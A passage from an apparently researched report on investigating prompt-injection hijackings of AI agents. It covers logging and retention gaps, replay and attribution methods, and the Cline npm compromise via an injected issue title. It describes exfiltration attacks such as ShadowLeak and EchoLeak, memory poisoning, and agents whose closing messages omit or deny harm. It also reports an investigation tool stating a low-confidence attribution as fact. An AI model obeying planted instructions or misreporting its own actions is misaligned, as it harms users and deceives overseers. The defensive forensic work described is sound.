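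| Part of the session | Attributes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | `gen_ai.operation.name`, `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | Type of operation, model requested, amount of text read |
| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Which tool ran, and an identifier that links the call to its result |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.name` | Which agent was running |
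| Content | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages`, `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Text sent to the model, its output, the tools it could call |

The attributes in the last row are the most useful for explaining a hijacking, but they are usually missing. OpenObserve, a monitoring company, notes that recording prompts and responses is opt-in. Greptime (2026) shows the same default in the library that records calls to OpenAI's models. With the defaults, the car-park trace would show that the assistant fetched messages, searched and sent something, but not which message contained the instruction or which file the assistant sent.

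One reason for the default is privacy. An older version, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, allowed software to capture prompts and responses but required a way to turn this off, partly because users may type sensitive or personal information.

The conventions are also still changing. OpenTelemetry gives both the model-call conventions and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* the status "Development", which means that names can change. It asks developers whose software already uses version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep that version as the default and offer the latest one as an option. Two up-to-date products can therefore label the same event differently. Some software doesn't follow the conventions. According to a forum post titled *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, Vercel's AI SDK, a popular toolkit for building AI applications,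 used its own names for prompts, responses and tools. Investigators who search a mixed set of logs only for the standard names would miss those records.

Claude Code illustrates how many settings a company may have to change to record an agent's activity. Tracing is off by default. When a company turns it on, the spans omit prompt text, tool input details and tool result content until the company changes three more settings. Even then, the trace contains no output from tool calls that end in an error, and by default the software truncates values at 60 KB. A company that enables a more detailed test version of tracing can also capture the system prompt, which the Compliance API leaves out.

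The basic telemetry is still useful. In Claude Code, each tool span has one child span for the wait for permission and another for execution. Niemi, writing for Elastic, lists a separate event that shows whether a person or an automatic rule approved the call. That could help investigators determine whether the employee had a chance to stop the hijacking.

Cowork sends no OpenTelemetry data until an administrator gives it a destination, according to Anthropic. Niemi writes that Cowork then includes full details automatically, but an Anthropic page says it sends only metadata unless the administrator enables content. The two accounts may describe different ways of deploying Cowork. Anthropic also warns that Cowork silently drops the data if the company's network rules do not allow the destination, so an administrator could believe logging is on when no data is arriving.

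### Missing records

In July 2025 Zack Korman, of the security company Pistachio, reported to Microsoft that Copilot could summarise a file without the audit log showing that it had accessed the file. Microsoft fixed the problem in mid-August, and Korman disclosed it that month. Microsoft did not assign a CVE ID, saying that customers had nothing to install, and told Korman that it did not plan to notify them.

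The fix cannot restore entries that Microsoft never created, so Copilot may have accessed a file before the fix even if the audit record doesn't list it. This affects searches for old leaks most, because a company that found no access to a confidential document in its 2025 logs may have been wrong to close the case. Microsoft's current guide to the audit records doesn't mention the gap, so an investigator who relied on it would have no reason to doubt the older entries.

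Smaller changes can have the same effect. Microsoft announced in *AccessedResources field populated in Purview for Meeting Copilot Interactions* (2024) that from March of that year it would log the meeting recordings that Copilot used. An empty field can indicate that Copilot used no recording only if the entry dates from after the change. Investigators therefore need to know what a product logged on the day of the incident, which may differ from what its documentation describes now.

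An investigator who requests the transcript of a session on a user's machine through Anthropic's interface may get a "not found" error for any of four reasons. The session may never have existed, it may belong to an organisation that the investigator's key cannot access, the customer may have had an agreement under which Anthropic stores nothing, or the retention period may have ended.

Gaps in a company's records are wider when an agent runs on the provider's servers. A company's firewall records traffic that crosses the company's own network, but a cloud agent fetches web pages and sends data from the provider's data centre. In 2025, the security firm Radware demonstrated an attack it called ShadowLeak, in which a hidden instruction in an email caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send out personal data from a connected Gmail account. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so nothing unusual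 would have appeared in the victim's own network logs. Radware reported the flaw privately, and OpenAI fixed it before Radware published its findings.

Monitoring software on employees' computers also misses agent sessions that run in the cloud. Speakeasy's *OpenAI Compliance Logs* notes that Codex tasks in the cloud produce no telemetry on the device. Anthropic warns that settings on employees' machines do not control the telemetry of Claude Code sessions in the cloud. The Compliance API does not cover those sessions either, although it does cover Cowork's cloud sessions. A company that wants its own continuous record of Claude Code's cloud sessions has to configure the export separately and in advance.

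If it hasn't, investigators can still look at the agent's session in the user's account and at the services the agent could access. Gmail or SharePoint may have logged the connection even though the company's firewall did not. Neither source is likely to provide everything a full trace would.

### Retention and privacy

Records also disappear on schedule. The periods range from 30 days to six years, and a few records have no fixed period at all.

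| Record | Default retention | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit records | 180 days under the standard audit plan | A longer policy on higher plans |
| OpenAI compliance logs | 30 days | The customer can export them and keep its own copy |
| Anthropic Activity Feed | 6 years | Recording starts only when the customer enables the Compliance API |
| Anthropic transcripts of sessions on users' machines | 6 years | The customer's own retention period; 30 days if it uses Anthropic's configuration for US health data |
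| Anthropic transcripts of cloud sessions | No default period | Deletion of the session, or of the chat or Slack channel it belongs to |
| Claude Code files on the user's machine | 30 days for most sessions | The user's or administrator's settings |
| OpenTelemetry data | Whatever the customer chooses | The customer's storage policy |

Suppose a company discovers that an agent leaked a file 45 days ago. Most local Claude Code transcripts from that day will be gone, and so will OpenAI's compliance logs unless the company exported them. The Copilot audit record should still exist, but the email or document it refers to may not. Whether the investigation succeeds could therefore depend on which product the employee used.

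A company can solve this by exporting the logs before they expire. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends storing each exported record with its source, the query, the time of the export and a hash, which is a short value calculated from the content. If anyone later changes the record, it will no longer match the stored hash.

Under a zero-data-retention agreement, the provider does not store the content of a request after processing it. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, OpenAI may keep API inputs and outputs for up to 30 days to run the service and detect abuse, and offers zero retention for some uses. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Codex CLI in Regulated Environments* that Codex on a developer's machine has zero retention by default, while Codex in the cloud follows the customer's workspace settings. However, OpenAI's *Governance* guide lists the text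 of prompts and responses among the Codex data that companies can export. A company should therefore test which Codex records it can retrieve before relying on either description.

There are good privacy reasons to keep few records. Vaughan points out that Codex sends the entire session with every request, including any source code in it, so a provider that stored the requests would hold a large part of a customer's private code. Anthropic does not mask passwords or personal data in its transcripts and tells customers to treat the transcripts as sensitive. A mail assistant's transcripts would contain messages from people who never agreed to let an AI company store them. A large archive of transcripts is also a target, since an attacker who broke into it could get the data without hijacking any agent.

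A zero-retention agreement makes a hijacking harder to investigate because it limits what the provider keeps, but the customer can still keep its own logs. OpenAI (2026) describes how its security team exports Codex prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections, then uses them to explain alerts from ordinary security software. A hospital or law firm could keep the same records on its own servers without leaving a copy with the provider. It would then have to protect them, decide which staff may read them, and meet any legal minimum retention period.

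A company without its own logs or the provider's probably cannot establish why the agent acted. It might still find the sent email or the deleted file, and several messages that could have caused the action, but it would have no way to tell which one did.

### What each record can answer

An investigator needs to know what the agent read, what it decided, what it did and under whose identity. In the table, "decided" includes the model's visible replies, the tool calls it requested and any approvals. The entries assume that the logs cover the session and have not expired. For OpenTelemetry, they also assume that the company has turned on tracing and event export but not content capture.

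| Record | What was read | What was decided | What was done | Under whose identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot audit records | References to files, emails and other resources, without their text | Message identifiers; the text may be available in activity explorer | Actions on each resource, and plugins used | User, plus the agent's identifier and version |
| Anthropic session transcripts | Text of prompts and tool results, but no images or PDFs | Replies and requested tool calls, without thinking | Tool calls and the results returned to Claude | User; for some cloud sessions, an agent and sometimes the person who started it |
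| Claude Code files on the user's machine | File contents, command output and pasted text | The conversation and requested tool calls | Commands and their output | Usually inferred from the account that holds the files |
| OpenAI conversation, application and Codex logs | Prompts, and items returned by connected apps | Responses, and tool calls in Codex | Requests to apps, and Codex tool activity | User and workspace |
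| OpenAI workspace agent logs | Memory reads and connector calls; returned text may be in the application log | The agent's messages | Connector calls, memory changes and the outcome of each run | User or agent; the connection may be a shared account |
| Claude Code OpenTelemetry data | Tool names, but not the text that the tools returned | Approval or refusal of tool calls | Which tools ran, for how long and whether they succeeded | User and organisation; a shared identity in Slack |

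## Reconstructing what the agent read, decided and did

Reading the logs is rarely enough to explain a hijacking. An investigator has to put them in order, find the first unwanted action, and show which piece of text caused it. The most convincing published way to show the cause is to give the model the same context again, with and without the suspect text, and count how often it repeats the action. The earlier steps narrow down what to test.

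### Preserving short-lived records

The investigator should first copy whatever will disappear soonest, before anyone restarts the agent. On OpenClaw, the personal assistant that Gruber and Hilgert examined, the runtime logs are the most urgent. OpenClaw deletes log files older than 24 hours when it starts up, so an employee who restarts it because it did something strange may destroy the record of what it did. OpenClaw also keeps a list of its subagents, which are helper agents it starts for part of a task, and may delete an entry within an hour of creating it.

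Some evidence that seems lost still survives. When a user deletes an OpenClaw session, the software renames the transcript and removes it from the index but leaves the file on disk. Backup copies of the configuration file can show which model and settings the agent had on an earlier date.

Nobody should ask the agent to explain its actions at this stage, because the exchange would add new text to the session and the agent might edit its memory files while answering.

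If this step fails, the investigator has the sent message but no record of what the model received before sending it. The context usually disappears when the request ends, so even a quick copy may come too late.

### Fixing the timeline

The investigator next has to merge the records into one sequence, but clocks on different systems often disagree. Suppose the mail server's clock is two minutes behind the assistant's. The assistant fetches the morning's messages at 9:00:00 and forwards the car-park plan at 9:00:40, but the server records the forwarding at 8:58:40. An investigator who trusted both clocks would conclude that the assistant sent the file before reading the stranger's email, and would wrongly rule the email out.

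Identifiers are more reliable than timestamps. OpenClaw gives each tool call an identifier that also appears in the result and the runtime logs, so an investigator can match a call to its result without relying on a clock. If a call appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript, Gruber and Hilgert suggest that somebody may have tampered with the transcript.

An effect that comes before its cause is a sign that the timeline is wrong. So is a tool result that matches no call.

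### Finding the first unwanted action

The action that raised the alarm may not be the first unwanted one. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent asked to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. Text on the release page makes the agent register an attacker's access key and later clear its memory, while it carries on with the user's task. If the memory clearing raised the alarm and the investigator looked no further back, the attacker's key would still work.

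Yao and colleagues compare each tool call with the user's request in three respects: the action, its target, and any conditions the user set. They also allow for supporting steps the user didn't mention. An employee who asks for a summary of the morning's messages has implicitly authorised the assistant to fetch them. The request does not cover a search for the car-park plan, so that search is the first unwanted action, even though the firm would notice only the forwarding.

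An agent can take an unwanted action without an injection. Yao and colleagues also checked 100 agent logs that contained no injected text, and judged that 25 of the 394 steps they could assess (about 6%) had genuinely departed from the user's request. These were ordinary errors. Until the investigator finds text that could have caused the search, an ordinary error remains a possible explanation.

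### Working back to the content

The investigator starts at the first unwanted action and reads backwards through the session. Gruber and Hilgert recommend checking whether the action came from a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the agent's own earlier reasoning. In a suspected hijacking, the investigator should also check every tool result, because most third-party text enters the context that way. For the mail assistant, the most likely sources are the messages it had just fetched.

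Two features of OpenClaw's transcripts can mislead an investigator. A subagent's transcript may label its instructions as a user's message even though the main agent wrote them. In long sessions, OpenClaw replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, so an email the agent read in those parts may have influenced a later action only through the summary.

Logs are sometimes too coarse to identify the content responsible. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) examines a case in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source program that writes research reports, gave a user incorrect information. An analyst could use the log to rule out a model error and manipulated web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the program's knowledge base. But the log did not show which document it was or which part of the code had loaded it. The source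 code contained 1,895 calls that could have let the text in, and the analyst could rule out only 377 of them from the log.

Cai and colleagues built a tool, Origin, that groups code by the kind of source it reads, such as web pages or stored documents. Analysts using it found the right call in all eight test incidents, across five applications. Origin works only where the program's code determines the order of the steps, so it does not cover agents like OpenClaw, whose model chooses each step. If the program did not log which file the call loaded, finding the call shows the developers where to add logging, but the user still doesn't know which file to delete.

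### Checking for lasting changes

A hijacking can continue after the session ends. In memory poisoning, malicious text enters the agent's memory in one session and causes harm in a later one. An investigator who examines only the later session may find no sign of the cause except a memory entry that looks like the agent's own note.

OpenClaw has several places where an instruction could persist. The agent's standing instructions are to read the two most recent daily memory files at the start of each session, and the software inserts a longer-term memory file into the system prompt. Other files hold periodic tasks and scheduled jobs. The investigator should compare all of these with versions from before the incident. If no backup exists, the transcript can help, because it records what the agent wrote whenever it edited a file, though not changes that a person or another program made directly.

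Tracing an injection across sessions is still experimental. Yao and colleagues tried it on 45 cases and found where the injected text had entered in more than 85% of them, but they consider the sample too small to generalize from.

A firm that skips this check might delete the stranger's email and close the case, only for the assistant to forward another file the next morning because of a note in its memory.

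### Sorting the possible causes

Even if the email caused the forwarding, it is only part of the explanation, since a differently designed assistant might have ignored it. Ezell and colleagues adapted methods that investigators use in fields such as aviation, where an accident usually has a chain of causes. They divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups:

- **System factors** are present every time the agent runs. They include its training data and methods, its system prompt, and the software around the model.
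- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular situation. They include the task, the available tools and the information the agent read.
- **Cognitive errors** are failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose a suitable action or to carry it out properly.

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable faults in behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do. The table applies their groups to the mail assistant.

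| Group | Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | The software passed a stranger's text to the model without checking it | System prompt, logs of the surrounding software, documentation and change logs |
| Contextual factors | The email contained an instruction, and the assistant could send files during a task that only required reading | The employee's request, the text of the messages, tool descriptions and permissions |
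| Cognitive errors | The model mistook the instruction for the employee's, or recognised it as a stranger's and followed it anyway | Reasoning traces, replies and tool calls |

Reasoning traces, replies, tool calls, timestamps and identifiers can also provide evidence about the first two groups. Several causes may apply at once, and the framework does not rank them. It lists hypotheses and the records an investigator needs to test each one.

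Ezell and colleagues applied it to EchoLeak, an attack in which an email caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal confidential data. They established from public information that the software around the model had neither filtered the email nor stopped the data from leaving. They could not determine whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden command as malicious or had recognised it and complied. They wanted detailed activity logs and the model's reasoning traces to settle that question.

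### Reasoning traces as evidence

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a model's reasoning trace, or thinking, may omit the real cause of the action that follows or contain a false one, even when it reads like an explanation.

A model's written reasoning often omits things that influenced its answer. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which models used hints to reach their answers but mentioned those hints in fewer than 20% of cases. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains how this can happen. The prompt can influence the answer directly as well as through the written reasoning. When the influence is direct, the reasoning may look plausible, and even correlate with the answer, without having produced it.

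Traces can also contain invented events. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers planted the concept of antibiotics in a small model before a user asked it for a haiku about a quark. The model wrote in its trace that the user had corrected the topic to antibiotics, which never happened, and it wrote about antibiotics. An investigator who reads in a trace that the employee asked for the car-park plan should therefore check the employee's actual request.

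A model's later explanations are no better. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes two cases in which DeepSeek-R1 left Einstein out of a list after researchers inserted hateful reasoning into its trace. When asked why, the model gave academic reasons, such as a focus on the 20th century, and did not mention the inserted text. Agents' closing messages can be equally misleading. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) found that the agent's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna.

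Investigators often cannot read the full reasoning trace. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries instead. They found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful, but a summary can't reveal a cause missing from the original trace.

These findings are hard to turn into an error rate for hijackings, because most of the experiments used questions or artificially inserted ideas, and *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier research in which faithfulness varied with the model and the task. They do show, however, that the email could have influenced the agent even if the trace never mentions it.

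A trace that repeats the email's instruction just before the search is more useful, because the investigator then knows which text to test. A trace can also help show what kind of error the model made. *Mind the GAP* looks for sessions in which the model's reasoning names a risk but the model makes a forbidden tool call anyway. If the mail assistant's session fit this pattern, that would suggest the model understood the danger and made a bad decision, though the investigator would still need other evidence to support the trace.

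### Tools that locate the responsible text

An agent doing research may take in hundreds of pages, which are hard to review by hand, so researchers have developed tools that search a long context for the text responsible for an output. *TracLLM* (2025) presents this as forensic analysis that starts from an incorrect answer and looks for the passages that led to it.

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared several such methods. In one test, each question came with about 11,000 words of context. The researchers inserted a malicious instruction at five random places, split the context into 100-word passages, and used each method to identify the five passages most responsible for the model's output. The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Precision is the share of identified passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that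 were identified.

| Method | How it works | Precision | Recall | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnTrace | Measures which passages the model gives most weight to internally | 0.99 | 0.81 | 22 |
| TracLLM | Searches through groups of passages | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |
| One passage at a time | Tests how likely each passage alone makes the output | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Leave one out | Removes each passage in turn | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
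| Self-citation | Asks the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 |

Removing one passage at a time works badly here because the other copies of the instruction still produce the same output. Self-citation has another weakness because attackers can inject an instruction to cite something else. The recall figures slightly understate how well the best methods performed, because an instruction that crossed a passage boundary contaminated two passages, so there were often more than five to find.

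These tests involved answers and summaries, not tool calls, and required the full context, which many products do not store. An investigator without access to the original model can use an open model, but the result then shows which text would have influenced the open model.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025) present *PromptLocate*, a tool that finds injected instructions without needing the original model. It splits a suspicious document into sections by meaning, uses a detector to find sections that contain injected instructions, and then looks nearby for material that does not fit the rest. They report accurate results on eleven datasets against eight existing attacks and eight designed to evade the tool. It could find the instruction in the stranger's email, but it would not show that the instruction caused the forwarding. It would also miss a planted falsehood that contained no instruction,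 as *AttnTrace* points out.

Yao and colleagues' tool, AgentTracer, is closer to what an investigator of the mail assistant would need. It starts from a known unwanted action and examines the log as far back as the user's most recent request. It uses the reasoning records to link each tool call to the earlier result that led to it, marks the calls that the request did not authorise, and traces them to an outside source.

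The researchers tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks, mixed with logs from 1,800 ordinary requests. It identified where the malicious text had entered in 94% of cases. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it also scored 94%, while seven alternatives scored between 40% and 76%. One alternative, a Codex agent that simply read the logs, scored 70%.

The test was easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the researchers gave the tool the unwanted action to trace. AgentTracer also depends on reasoning records. When the researchers replaced its map of decisions with one based only on the order of the calls, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% in that test. Even at 94% accuracy, the tool would identify the wrong text or none in about one case in 17, so a firm should test the result before accusing a sender.

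### Replaying the decision

In a replay, the investigator gives the model the same context again and checks whether it requests the same action. A close replay needs:

- the same version of the model and of the agent framework
- the same settings, such as the temperature (which controls how much chance affects the output) and, where available, the random seed
- the complete context, in its original order
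- the recorded tool results, not newly fetched ones

The investigator should also disconnect the real tools, because the replay only has to record the model's attempt to send a file, not actually send it.

An investigator can replay a whole session or a single decision. Wang, Alam and colleagues did both in their study of publicly reported agent incidents. To replay single decisions, they stopped each harmful session just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times. With the mail assistant, the investigator would stop the replay just after the messages arrived and see whether the model asked to search for the plan. Stopping later would make the test less clear, because the context would include output that the email might already have influenced.

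Replays also need a control, since the assistant might have searched for the plan without the injection. As their control for injections, Wang, Alam and colleagues put neutral text of the same length in place of the injected text, so that little else changed. Across their 108 reconstructions, some of which had no attacker, five current models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of sessions and in at most 1% of controls.

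If several emails are suspect, the investigator can replay the request with only one of them present each time. Replacing one email at a time could miss the cause, because two emails might contain the same instruction and replacing either one alone would then change nothing. This is why the leave-one-out method did so badly in *AttnTrace*.

Replays can test other causes too. The investigator could keep the email and, for example, add a warning about instructions in messages to the system prompt. Wang, Alam and colleagues made such changes to 208 harmful sessions. In 62 of them, two or more separate changes each at least halved the rate of harm, so harm in a single session can have several causes.

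A failed replay is much harder to interpret. Wang, Alam and colleagues reconstructed twelve published injection attacks on commercial products, including EchoLeak, and saw harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. In 58 of the 166 sessions they logged, the injected text never reached the model. Some public reports also omitted product details that the attack depended on. They later reran eight of the attacks, and five worked on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini. An investigator should therefore confirm that every replay contained the suspect email, and should not rule the email out just because the attack failed on a newer model.

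### How many replays are enough

Suppose the investigator replays the mail assistant's decision 40 times, 20 with the stranger's email in the context and 20 with neutral text in its place. The model generates a request to search for the car-park plan in 18 of the replays with the email and in none of the others. If the email made no difference, the chance that all 18 requests would fall in the email group would be about 2 in a billion.

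Zero out of 20 does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the model searches for the plan at a rate *p* without the email, the chance of seeing no searches in 20 replays is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Without the email, the assistant might therefore still search for the plan up to about 14% of the time. Wang, Alam and colleagues use a slightly more cautious formula, which gives an upper bound of about 20% after 15 replays without harm and 11% after 30.

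These rates also help establish whether the email caused the search in the original session. Suppose the assistant searches for the plan in 90% of sessions with the email, as measured, and in as many as 14% without it. In 100 sessions like the original, it would search for the plan in 90, and at most 14 of those searches would have happened anyway. The email would then have been necessary for at least 76 of the 90 searches, or 84%. This is strong evidence that the email caused the original search, provided that the replay matched the original conditions.

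Twenty replays are less useful for ruling out an email as the cause. If an email causes the unwanted action 5% of the time, the chance that the action doesn't occur in any of 20 replays is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

| True rate of the unwanted action | Chance that 20 replays show none | Replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in a million | 5 |
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
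| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

A 5% success rate can still be worthwhile for an attacker, who would hijack about 50 assistants by sending the email to 1,000. An investigator who cannot reproduce an incident should therefore report the number of replays and the upper bound on the success rate, not just that the attempt failed. More replays reduce the uncertainty due to chance, but they cannot correct for missing context or a different model version.

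## Attributing a hijacking: the Cline package compromise

A replay can show that an email made an agent send a file. It cannot show who wrote the email, or who should have kept the agent from obeying it. "Attribution" can refer to any of three questions, which need different evidence:

- **Which content caused the action?** Investigators answer this from the agent's context, its tool calls and, where possible, a replay.
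- **Who planted the content?** Investigators need to know which account posted it, when someone posted or edited it, and where the account's owner signed in from. The host of the content holds these records, and outsiders can see only some of them.
- **Who is answerable for the agent having obeyed?** The relevant facts include the agent's permissions, the default settings of its components, and any earlier warnings about the flaw. People who agree on all of these can still disagree about the answer, because they expect different things of each party.

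In the car-park example, the firm might prove that the email caused the forwarding and still know nothing about the sender except an address. That address might belong to another victim whose account the attacker was using.

The compromise of the coding agent Cline in February 2026 raised all three questions. Investigators recovered the planted text but could not identify who planted it, and commentators disagreed about who else was at fault.

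### From private report to unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent whose developers work in public on GitHub. Its command-line version is a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Anyone who holds Cline's npm publishing token, which works like a password, can release a new version. In December 2025 the maintainers added a second agent, which used Anthropic's Claude to sort issues (GitHub's term for bug reports and requests). This triage agent read issue titles, which any GitHub user could write, and it could run commands in a build system. That system shared stored files with the builds that held Cline's publishing tokens.

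The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw later that month. Most of the disclosure dates below come from his blog post, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). The 28 January entry comes from Michael Bargury's forensic report, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). The times on 17 February come from Cline's advisory, which OSV republished as *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), and from the security firm StepSecurity's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026).

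| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times to reach Cline and receives only a ticket number |
| 28 January | An unidentified account plants an injection in the title of an issue on Cline's repository |
| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly builds fail in an unusual way |
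| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the triage agent about 30 minutes later and starts replacing its credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to hold working Cline credentials; Khan tells Cline |
| 11 February | Cline replies that it has revoked all the old publishing tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC (3:26 am Pacific) | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline, 2.3.0, on npm |
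| 17 February, 11:40 UTC | StepSecurity's monitoring flags the release |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean replacement, and seven minutes later marks 2.3.0 as one to avoid |

StepSecurity's alert came 14 minutes after the release. According to Likhith, earlier versions had come from Cline's automated build, with signed evidence of their origin, but someone had published this one by hand from Cline's own npm account. The security firm Endor Labs noted in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* that Cline had apparently switched on the automated method without switching off publishing by token.

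The program itself was the same as in the previous version. The only addition was a command that installed the personal assistant OpenClaw. Likhith warned that OpenClaw could give an attacker lasting access to a machine. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Henrik Plate of Endor Labs considered the impact low because the command did not start OpenClaw's background service.

Likhith put downloads at about 4,000 over roughly eight hours. The technology news site LWN counted each download as a developer's machine in its headline, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Automated build systems also download packages, so the number of developers affected was probably lower.

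Cline could have prevented the release a week earlier, but on 9 February it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 11 February it told Khan that it had audited every version published between 21 December and 9 February, including 41 on npm, and had found nothing unauthorised. Such an audit cannot rule out that someone has stolen a token but not yet used it. Cline wrote to Khan again on 17 February to correct its earlier reply and explain that it had deleted the wrong token.

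### What is recorded and what is inferred

Bargury investigated with Raptor, a security research tool built on Claude Code. Raptor found the planted issue in GH Archive, a public record of activity on GitHub. The account opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January, then closed it five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". GitHub no longer shows the issue, so without the archive Bargury would have had no copy of the hostile text.

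The table grades each link in the usual account of the case, using the evidence that Khan, Bargury, StepSecurity and Cline's advisory provide.

| Link | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could give the triage agent text to read | Recorded | The agent's settings, in Cline's public code |
| An account planted an injection on 28 January | Recorded | The copy in GH Archive |
| The triage agent read it | Inferred | The agent ran automatically on new issues and received their titles |
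| The triage agent obeyed it | Inferred | A similar text worked every time Khan tried it on a copy of the repository |
| Somebody tampered with files that the nightly build used | Inferred | Unusual build failures a few days later |
| The build leaked the npm token | Inferred | The build had access to the token, and someone claimed to hold it |
| Someone used a stolen token to publish 2.3.0 | Recorded | npm's data on the release, and Cline's advisory |
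| The account that planted the issue also published 2.3.0 | Unknown | No direct evidence |
| A named person controlled the account | Unknown | No public identification |

The first two entries in the table are the flaw and the planted content. The hijacking is in the inferred part. Khan's tests are good evidence that Claude would have obeyed, but they replayed the attack on a copy, using Khan's own text. Neither Khan nor Bargury reproduces a log of what the triage agent did on 28 January. Khan had to turn on more detailed logging in the copy, so Cline's log of the 28 January run may be less informative than the test log.

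A chain of inferences is less certain than any single inference in it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four inferred links is 90% likely if the links before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so an investigator who is fairly confident of each link would still have about a one-in-three chance of being wrong about at least one.

### Whether the injection yielded the token

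Many published accounts treat it as settled that the attacker got the token through the injection, including LWN's and the security firm Snyk's *How "Clinejection" Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026). The Hacker News calls this "exactly what happened", although the same article states that nobody knows who was behind the release. Bargury's first post on the case, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise*, describes the planted issue as the "confirmed" way in.

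Others were more careful. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method of theft "has not been publicly confirmed". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, which lists a post-mortem by Cline among its reports, uses the word "reportedly". On 18 February, the security company Superagent (2026) treated the flaw and the release as two separate incidents. Khan thought it unclear whether whoever tampered with the builds had got in through the triage agent, but called that agent the most obvious path.

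The case that the injection led to the compromise rests partly on which token the attacker used. Cline's nightly build had access to a token that could also publish production versions, because test and production versions shared one npm package. In its letter of 17 February, Cline said the release was published with the exposed token, which it had meant to revoke after Khan's disclosure.

The timing also fits. Bargury found that the account kept opening and closing test issues until 31 January, the day the unusual build failures began. Khan recognised the failures as a trace of Cacheract, a tool Khan had written and published to demonstrate this kind of tampering. This trace appears when the tampering goes partly wrong, so it is stronger evidence that someone interfered with the build than that they gained anything from it.

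The anonymous email of 10 February may be the best evidence that somebody had the token by then. The sender claimed to hold working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, a registry of editor extensions. Khan's post had described those credentials the day before, so knowing about them proves little. But the claim that they still worked could have been true for npm, because the exposed token turned out to be active at a time when Cline believed it had revoked everything. The sender may have known this from testing the token, though a bluffer could also have guessed it.

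None of this shows the token leaving the build. An attacker could have copied it from a maintainer's computer, or reached the build's stored files through a flaw that nobody has described. The triage agent's log from 28 January and a record of the nightly build's outgoing connections would probably settle the question. Without those records, the injection is the most likely explanation, because any other requires a separate theft of the same token within about three weeks of a documented attempt to get into the build system.

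### Why the culprit is still unnamed

The planted issue led Bargury to an account whose name imitated that of GitHub's own automation. The account and the scripts it stored on GitHub have since disappeared. Raptor searched GH Archive and the Internet Archive for the main script but found no copy, so the script can't be used to find out where the attacker meant to send stolen data. The email address in the account's code changes did not lead to a known person.

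The release provides even less evidence of who the attacker was. Whoever published it used Cline's token, so npm's public data lists Cline's own account as the publisher. OpenClaw is public software and, as one LWN reader pointed out, it does nothing until someone gives it keys to a language model. The attacker's keys would have been a clue, but the release contained none. GitHub and npm may hold sign-in records that would help, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

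On 27 January the same account had tested a different kind of attack on a practice repository that, according to Bargury, the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. From this, Bargury concludes that the account belonged to a bug hunter and that the release was probably a demonstration. This would explain the harmless addition to the package but would not identify the person, and Cline, unlike New Relic, had not invited the testing.

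It is also unclear whether there was one culprit or two. In Bargury's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), the working record of the investigation, Raptor rated its confidence that the account had published the package as "LOW" and noted there was no direct evidence. Bargury's report the next day gave a single "HIGH confidence" attribution for both the planting and the publication. The report's evidence about the account concerns GitHub activity and does not connect the account to npm. Someone else could have bought, found or received the token.

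### How disclosure complicated the search

Raptor first attributed the compromise to Khan. Its summary, recorded in *Claude Code transcript*, stated as fact that Khan had run a "controlled proof-of-concept" after Cline ignored the private report. The summary left out that the fuller report behind it rated the link between Khan and the account as only medium confidence, based on the timing, the technique and the way the account had cleaned up.

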